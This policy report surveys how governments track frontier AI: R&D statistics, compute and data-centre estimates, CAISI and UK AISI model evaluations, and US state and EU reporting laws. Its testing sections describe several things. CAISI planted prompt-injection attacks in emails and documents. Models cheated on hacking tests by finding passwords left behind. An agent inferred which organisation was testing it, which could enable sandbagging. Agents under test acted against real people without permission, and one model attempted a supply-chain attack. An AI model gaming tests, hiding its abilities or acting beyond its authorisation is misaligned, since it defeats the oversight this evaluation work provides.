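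Officials elsewhere in government can't obtain companies' original survey answers. The Census Bureau and CAISI, which tests companies' AI models, are both part of the Commerce Department, but confidentiality law prevents the bureau from telling CAISI what those companies spend. Outside researchers can apply to use the data in secure centres, as long as they protect the companies' identities. Confidentiality probably makes companies answer more honestly, so removing it to learn about five AI developers might make other companies' figures less accurate.

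Two companies could also run identical experiments and report quite different R&D spending because one bought its chips and the other rented them. When a company buys equipment that lasts for years, it reports the price as capital spending, and only the yearly loss of value, called depreciation, counts as R&D. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips for research and writes them off evenly over five years. Its reported R&D rises by $2 billion a year, although it had all the chips from the start. A company that rented the same chips would probably report the whole rent as R&D as it paid it.

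The survey does ask about capital spending. American companies spent $38 billion in 2023 on buildings, equipment and other assets for R&D, of which the information industry spent $7.8 billion. But an AI company can use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so it has to decide how much of their cost to count as R&D.

### The cost of delay

The $29 billion estimate for 2021 appeared in NCSES's summary three years after that year ended. A specialist could have found it sooner in the detailed tables, which probably came out in 2023, judging by their publication number. But a busy official is more likely to see the summary.

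How much three years matters depends on how fast the quantity grows. If it doubles every $d$ months, then over a delay of $t$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has recently doubled about every nine months, a rate that would multiply it sixteenfold in three years. AI spending in the survey grew more slowly, from $29 billion to $65 billion in two years, doubling about every 21 months.

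| Publication | Months after the year ended | Growth since then, if doubling every 9 months | Growth since then, if doubling every 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for 2021 (December 2024) | 36 | 16 times | 3.3 times |
| *Science and Engineering Indicators* for 2023 (May 2026) | 29 | 9.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Survey release for 2024 (due October 2026) | 22 | 5.4 times | 2.1 times |

So an official who treated the $29 billion figure as current in December 2024 probably underestimated spending by a factor of about three. Someone who used equally old data on chips could have been wrong by a factor of sixteen.

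Other official figures take just as long to appear. On 17 August 2026, NCSES (2026) released 2023 data from a companion survey of American businesses. In November, the St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) described AI-related research spending as surging, but its main figures were also for 2023.

NCSES could shorten the delay without a new survey, because it already asks companies what they expect to spend on R&D in the following year. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* uses these projections for its 2024 estimates. The projections seem to have been accurate. *Science and Engineering Indicators* put business R&D in 2024 at an estimated $769 billion, and the survey total that SSTI later reported, which leaves out the smallest companies, was $765 billion. A similar projection for AI would give officials a figure about a year earlier. It would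 probably be less accurate, because total R&D grows by a few per cent a year and is much easier to predict than AI R&D.

A short quarterly survey of the biggest developers would be even better. Companies with 250 or more employees did 89% of the AI R&D in 2021, so NCSES could leave out thousands of small firms and still cover most of the spending.

### Chips, data centres and company accounts

The research group Epoch AI cannot compel companies to answer, but it publishes estimates that are far more up to date. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), it estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data run to the middle of 2026, a few months before publication.

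Epoch AI estimates total computing power mainly from chipmakers' financial reports and analysts' estimates. It works out how many chips of each type the companies sold, then multiplies that number by the chip's rated speed. The price is often the least certain input. If a manufacturer earns $40 billion from a chip with an average price between $30,000 and $40,000, it sold between 1 million and 1.3 million of them. Google designs AI chips largely for its own use, so there may be no sales revenue from which to estimate their number.

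Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because an estimate that is 20% too high in every quarter still gives the right doubling time. But small errors in the doubling time compound. Over three years, a doubling time of eight months means about 23-fold growth, while ten months means about 12-fold.

A separate estimate, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), covers how much work AI agents could do on all chips sold to date. This capacity grew faster than chip sales, largely because newer chips are better at running agents, and Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. An official worried about attacks on a power company could use the figure to gauge how many agents could be at work at once.

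Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI follows their construction using satellite images, building permits and company statements. It can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, first, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. The method is not precise enough to justify three digits, because identical cooling units can run at different speeds and a company may install them months before the chips arrive.

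An official can turn such a figure into a rough limit on training compute. Assume that each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws 1.9 kilowatts, that it can do $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, and that it achieves 40% of this in practice. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days, or about $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, the total would be

$$\frac{946{,}000}{1.9} \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 4 \times 10^{27}$$

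operations. A company that used half the chips for customers and trained for 45 days would reach only a quarter of that, and from above the site would look the same. The calculation is most useful for ruling things out. A company with access to a tenth of this power couldn't have done the same training run in 90 days.

Satellite images don't show whose model is running at a site. Developers rent computing power from several cloud companies and spread their work across many sites, and one site may serve dozens of customers. A government could improve on Epoch AI's estimates because regulators can ask an electricity supplier how much power a site uses, and customs officers can count imported chips.

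Company accounts are audited and published quickly, but they rarely list AI separately. Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States report every quarter, usually within a few weeks of the quarter's end. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta together reported about $84 billion of R&D worldwide in 2023. That is more than NCSES's figure for AI R&D by all American businesses, but the accounts don't show how much of it went to AI. Companies without publicly traded shares may publish no accounts, so officials often depend on leaks and on what investors tell journalists.

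These sources are most useful together. If a developer reports flat spending while a supplier's accounts and a new building suggest that it has doubled its chips, an official has good reason to ask the developer what it is training.

### What these records leave out about capability

None of these records shows what AI models can do, or how quickly a given ability is getting cheaper.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. The average rate would have produced only about a 47-fold drop in 18 months, so the rate varies widely between tasks.

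Suppose an AI agent can break into a copy of a power company's network, but needs so many attempts that the computing costs $100,000. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, the same break-in costs about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. At the start, mainly governments and well-funded gangs could afford to try it on many companies, but two years later a teenager could too. Global chip sales would not reveal this change, since at the recent rate they would simply have grown about sixfold over the two years. NCSES would probably not yet have published its figures for even the first year.

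Better chips both raise the computing power sold and make each answer cheaper, so multiplying the two rates counts some of the progress twice. The product, 2.5 × 13 or about 32, therefore overstates how many times more AI work of a given quality the world can do each year. The cost figures also cover only abilities that some model already has, so they don't show when a model will first manage something new, which is often what a minister most wants to know.

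## Government testing of AI models

The only way to find out what a model can do is to test it. The American and British governments each have a body that does this, CAISI and UK AISI respectively, and both have published enough detail to show how they work.

### How a test works

To test an unreleased model, a government needs an agreement with the developer, because only the developer can provide access. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the voluntary American agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Governments can test models with public weights without an agreement, so they can often examine a foreign rival's model more freely than a domestic company's.

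In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested the model and explained its methods in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They used the American models in the comparison through online services, which don't require a tester to have the weights.

A company can safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters around it. For its tests of ability, CAISI used versions of the strongest American models without the filters, because a blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have carried it out. CAISI left the trained refusals in place in every model. The public can't get the unfiltered versions, so this kind of test depends on help from the companies.

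CAISI chose nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. The one closest to the power company question is ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

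Evaluators use the word elicitation for the effort to get a model's best performance out of it. CAISI put each model inside a simple agent program, which lets the model take an action, look at the result and try again. It limited the work on most of these agent tasks by counting tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads and writes:

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

Here $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ is the number of new tokens it reads, and $I$ is the total number it reads, including its own earlier steps, which an agent rereads many times. The limit for a set of hacking puzzles was 1 million. A model could reach it by writing 400,000 tokens and reading 18.5 million, of which 1 million were new.

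Small choices at this stage change the results. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics problems, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy of the model was working properly.

To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model, $\theta_i$, and the difficulty of each task, $\delta_j$, from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

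$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 (CAISI, 2026). The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so it should solve around 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

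Finally, the agency writes up the results and decides who sees them. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out, and published it on 17 July. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it came out. The day before CAISI published the assessment, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which turned out to be better at hacking.

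### CAISSI's budget, staff and agreements

CAISSI has a broad mandate for a small organisation. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the US economy;
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- helping companies deploy AI securely;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

This helps explain why CAISI's full public evaluations in 2026 were of Chinese models. Other agencies lead the classified test of hacking ability under the June 2026 executive order, as Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing.

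An Associated Press story carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP had earlier put it at $15 million. Neither amount would pay for much. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that a much stronger version of the agency would need $155–275 million to set up, including secure computing, and then $67–155 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the agency's budget to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the agency would need. FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat told colleagues she would have voted for it. The agency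 may get more money, but it would still need time to build a team of experienced testers.

CAISI describes its teams as small. They include software engineers, AI researchers, measurement scientists and specialists in cybersecurity and biological security. They work in Washington and San Francisco, and all must be US citizens. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, lasted four days as director in the spring of 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

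The agency has nevertheless gained access to more companies. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities. These agreements cover most of the leading American developers, though not Meta.

In such an agreement, the company doesn't want its weights to leak, and the agency doesn't want the company to see its secret test questions. In March 2026 CAISI announced a collaboration with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software is meant to allow evaluations without the company handing over its weights or the agency handing over its questions. Protecting the questions matters for any test run over a company's online service, because they pass through servers the agency doesn't control.

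### What CAISI found about Chinese models

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives these scores, in per cent, for seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview are Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Builds attacks on Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
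| PortBench | Rewrites programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answers olympiad science questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solves school contest mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

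CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The gap appears in hacking and in PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. An official who saw only the last two rows would think that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

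CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which reduces the concern that an American agency tracking competition with China would choose tests that favour American models. British testers also found a gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The exact number of months depends on the tasks, so officials should put more weight on the narrowing of the gap, which UK AISI measured with its own tests throughout.

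CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, an agent that reads someone's email may come across a message telling it to send files to a stranger. CAISI planted such attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and scored each model on whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against it. None of the 31 worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models but not as long as the American models. This second result is weaker because it comes from only one malicious task, delivered in one way.

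The safeguards against misuse were more worrying. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse the model just by asking.

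### UK AISI and the test of Kimi K3

UK AISI began testing models in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. Its technical team had grown to over 30 researchers by May 2024. Judging by the American budget figure, it gets around $80 million a year. It has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, much like CAISI's. It also produces software that other testers use. For example, the agent program in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 came from Inspect, a free testing toolkit that UK AISI released in 2024.

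For two years, UK AISI shared its results mostly with companies and the rest of government, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published its first overview for the public. The overview covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's factsheet on it, *AI Security Institute* (2025). UK AISI has published many individual results since.

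UK AISI runs two kinds of hacking test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the first, a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks test specific skills, such as breaking codes or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI has found that the length of the tasks in this set that models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

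The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, and GPT-5.5 was the second.

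In July 2026 the British and American bodies tested Kimi K3 together. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report ten attempts at "The Last Ones", each with a limit of 100 million tokens:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
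| Chrome flaws with full control achieved, out of 41 | 0 | not given | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

One success in ten attempts could still matter because attackers can try again. If the true rate is 10%, someone who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success. Cost would not be a major obstacle. At the prices CAISI gives for DeepSeek V4, even an attempt that used 100 million output tokens, the more expensive kind, would cost $348, so 22 attempts would cost less than $8,000, though Kimi K3's prices may differ. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to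 about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The test range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route for the attack. For the official with the power company question, the result suggests that a poorly defended office network is at risk once an intruder has a foothold, but it doesn't show whether the model could get that foothold or reach the equipment that controls the power.

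### The new American benchmarks

In July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, the programme Kelley reported on. Its test data is secret, so developers can't train their models on the answers. NIST has already graded private companies' products in its facial recognition tests.

DualChem followed in October. Scale AI, which sells testing services to governments and companies, built it under a research agreement it signed with the agency in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making substances, where the same method could produce a medicine or a poison. Earlier benchmarks mostly used plainly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

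Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. FedScoop reports that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected more refusals when the danger was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem is meant to help measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A score of 67% is only indirect evidence of uplift. The missing third might include an essential step, or a novice might find all of it in a textbook. To measure uplift directly, testers can give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. In late 2026 NIST published draft guidance on evaluating uplift, with comments open until February 2027.

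Scale has a commercial interest in this work. It hopes to build more government benchmarks, and Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, develops models that DualChem might grade. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, says government has to analyse the results and make the decisions. To do that properly, CAISSI would need chemists who could have written some of the questions.

### Limits of the tests and how evaluators respond

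A capability test usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do. UK AISI has found that giving AI agents more computing power in a test changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. This last effect complicates comparisons by CAISI, which gives every model the same computing budget to make them fair. If newer models make better use of long runs, a small budget will understate both their scores and their lead over older models.

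Evaluators respond by raising the limits. UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test early when the answer is already clear, which saves computing power for cases where it isn't. But CAISI also tested only models with their trained refusals intact, and a criminal with the weights of GLM-5.2 could remove those refusals.

Scores can also be too high. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. For example, a model can score points by finding the password in a file the testers left behind, without having the skill being tested. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but these records are long, so UK AISI has built software to help search them. An official who receives a score should ask whether anyone has checked how the model got it.

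A model may also behave differently if it knows that it is being tested. In an experiment published in April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still worked out the organisation's name, identified a staff member, and pieced together a timeline of some of the organisation's research. This information would have been enough for a model to hold back deliberately in a test, though the experiment doesn't show that this agent would have done so.

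UK AISI has compared ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, in a game where one team prepared the models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. It also studies when models act against their users' intentions. Both are sensible steps, but a test for sandbagging works best on the kind its designers thought of, and evaluators can't assume that a clever model would sandbag that way.

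More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can also be more dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says that work remains. Cutting a test off from the internet is safer, but makes it easier for a model to notice that its environment is fake.

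Testers often have very little time. Those assessing Kimi K3 published their results a week after the model appeared and before its weights were due for release. Because of how Moonshot AI was hosting the model, they could run only some of their tests, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary and gave the estimate a wider margin of error, which was honest but would still leave a minister who had to decide that week uncertain.

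CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2 with the weights on its own servers. That is most of the thirty days that American officials get with a new model under the voluntary scheme. The May 2026 agreements help a little because they allow testing to continue after release. But if anyone can download a model, finding a danger in the second month is too late to prevent the model from spreading.

Public benchmarks quickly become less useful for comparing models. On the three mathematics contests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, all the models scored at least 95%, so the contests no longer distinguish between them. The answers may also end up in training data. "The Last Ones" is becoming less useful too, since at least four closed models had completed it before Kimi K3 did. Evaluators are responding with harder tests and secret ones, such as PortBench and NIST's new programme, but outsiders can't check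 whether the questions in secret tests are any good.

Even a good score is hard to turn into a level of risk. CAISI has written that it is often unclear what an AI evaluation measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. If DualChem's 600 questions were a random sample of dual-use chemistry questions, the best model's score of 67% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But experts picked the questions, so nobody can say how well the score predicts the model's accuracy on problems a real poisoner would face.

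Repeating a test can also give a different result. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint test with Britain a few weeks later. The 2.6-point difference, about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, may come from chance or from changes in the set-up. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, issued in draft in early 2026, gives guidance on making such tests more consistent and easier to repeat. Better statistics will help with differences like this one, but a minister who wants to know how many power companies have a network as weak as the one in the simulation will need people who know those companies.

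### Testing in other countries

Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network on AI evaluation, which the American agency founded in November 2024. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members have run tests together and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on common methods. China isn't a member, although several of the models that members test are Chinese.

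Japan has also begun to publish test results. On 30 October 2026, its AI Safety Institute released an evaluation of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. The evaluation appeared 11 weeks after the model, slower than the month CAISI took for GLM-5.2, but Japan's tests will be more valuable if the United States stops publishing its own. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped releasing its research, although NIST's list of CAISI publications includes one on GLM-5.3.

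Most countries have less than this. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, scoring each on 22 indicators in six areas. Most countries did fairly well on institutions, meaning that some office was responsible for the subject. They did worse on technical evaluation, checking whether companies comply and holding them to account. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing reports of AI incidents.

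The survey has an unusual mix of contributors, including researchers at Cambridge and in Beijing and staff of Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, some of which develop AI models. Qiao and colleagues warn against reading it as a ranking. Because it relies on public documents, it would also miss a capable testing team inside an intelligence agency and overrate an institute that does little work. The general pattern is still plausible, because a government can announce an institute quickly but needs years to build a team that can run "The Last Ones" and tell whether the model cheated.

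## What the law lets governments demand from AI companies

CAISI and UK AISI work under voluntary agreements. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose some goodwill, but neither body could make it hand over an unreleased model. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require more from developers.

### Voluntary access, reporting duties, document requests and inspections

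Suppose that a developer's own testers have watched its newest model break into a copy of a power company's network, and the developer would rather not discuss it. How much a government finds out depends on the kind of access it has:

- Voluntary access gives officials whatever the developer offers. This developer could decline, or offer an older model, and officials would learn only that it was reluctant.
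- A duty to report brings officials the facts that the rule names, without their having to ask. If the rule names only incidents that hurt someone, the developer can leave out the break-in.
- A power to request documents reaches records that the developer never meant to share, such as the raw results of the test. Officials have to know enough to ask for them, though, and they can't obtain the results of a test that nobody ran.
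- A power to inspect or test lets officials produce their own evidence, for instance by setting the model loose on their own copy of the network. They need skilled testers for this, and they need to know that the model exists.

The main American and European rules combine these kinds of access differently, and not all of them are in force:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What officials can get |
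|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Nothing now |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force | Up to 30 days with a model, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration |
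| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Notifications, documents and access for tests |

### The federal orders of 2023 and 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, using a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that companies had to notify the government of plans to train such a model, describe how they would reduce its hazards, and disclose what their testers found when they attacked it. Those tests covered biological threats, hacking and the model's ability to copy itself. But the order did not require any specific test, so a developer that had never tested its model for hacking would have had no hacking results to disclose.

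President Trump rescinded the order on the day he took office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a proposed rule to make the reports regular. Since then, no federal rule has required companies to announce that they are about to train a frontier model, and neither state law does.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on voluntary access. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, an agency whose secrecy worries some critics, then decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

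The order provides for access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, so a developer that allowed only two days would still be within its terms. The order also covers only hacking, and it gives the NSA no way to test an unreleased model that the developer keeps to itself.

Voluntary access can still reveal a lot once a company agrees to it. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to be questioned more closely about how they designed and trained their models. It also notes that Congress could go further. The order's promise not to create a licence limits only what that part of the order authorises, and one existing bill would require tests of certain models before release. In the autumn President Trump added a safety framework for the industry, but Duball describes it as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California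 DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

### California and New York

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature) share most of their wording. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and reserve the heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

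SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. So a developer could comply after running weak tests, as long as it didn't misrepresent the risk.

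Other information goes to officials in confidence:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
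| Internal use of models | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the office has to agree to another schedule |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to add reporting duties | None in general | Yes |

Neither law lets the receiving office inspect a company or test a model. The summaries on internal use are the most unusual requirement, because they concern models the public may never see. But SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to review them, as it does incident reports. It also lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government, but doesn't mention passing on the summaries. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Legislature, 2026) lets New York's office share both.

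The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained a very capable model but sold nothing would have no revenue, so California would not require a framework or the summaries from it unless it belonged to a group whose revenue met the test. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

President Trump has also issued an order against state AI laws. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the order doesn't override those laws by itself, so companies should assume that both states' rules remain in force unless a court or a further federal decision changes that. Illinois will join the two states in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

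### The EU's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission all three compulsory kinds of access. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than $10^{25}$ operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

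The Commission can demand documents from any of these developers. If the documents don't show whether a developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for the source code. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a developer with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or two hundred times New York's largest penalty for a single violation.

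The developer with the power company problem would find it much harder to stay quiet under the EU AI Act, but only if it wanted to sell in Europe. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model kept in an American laboratory may fall outside it.

### What a compute threshold catches

Take a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion word-pieces of training text. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

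$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is nine times the European line, so the developer would have to notify the Commission as soon as it settled on the plan. It is just below the American line, so in California and New York the model would not count as a frontier model at all.

Later training can push a model over the threshold, because both state laws add any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the original total. Training this model on another 2 trillion word-pieces would add $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and bring the total to $1.02 \times 10^{26}$, just over the threshold. A developer close to a threshold therefore has a reason to stop training early or to count operations in a way that keeps the total low.

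The model's design matters just as much, because many large models use only some of their weights for each word-piece, and only those weights count towards $N$. If the trillion-weight model used 50 billion at a time, its training would take about $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than half the European threshold. Distillation also leaves a gap, because neither state law mentions the compute that went into the stronger model whose outputs the developer trained on.

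The estimates that Barnett cites for better methods, from threefold to sixtyfold a year, show how long a line might last. If a model today needs $C_0$ operations and the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, an equally capable model will slip below a line $L$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/L)}{\ln g}$$

years. A model trained with $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, roughly what the largest data centre could manage in 90 days, would have an equal below $10^{26}$ after about 11 months at the fastest rate and about 3.4 years at the slowest.

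As companies acquire more chips, more of them cross the threshold. On the same assumptions, that data centre could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about five and a half hours and $10^{26}$ in a little over two days. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models can end up covering ordinary products while missing a small, efficient and dangerous model.

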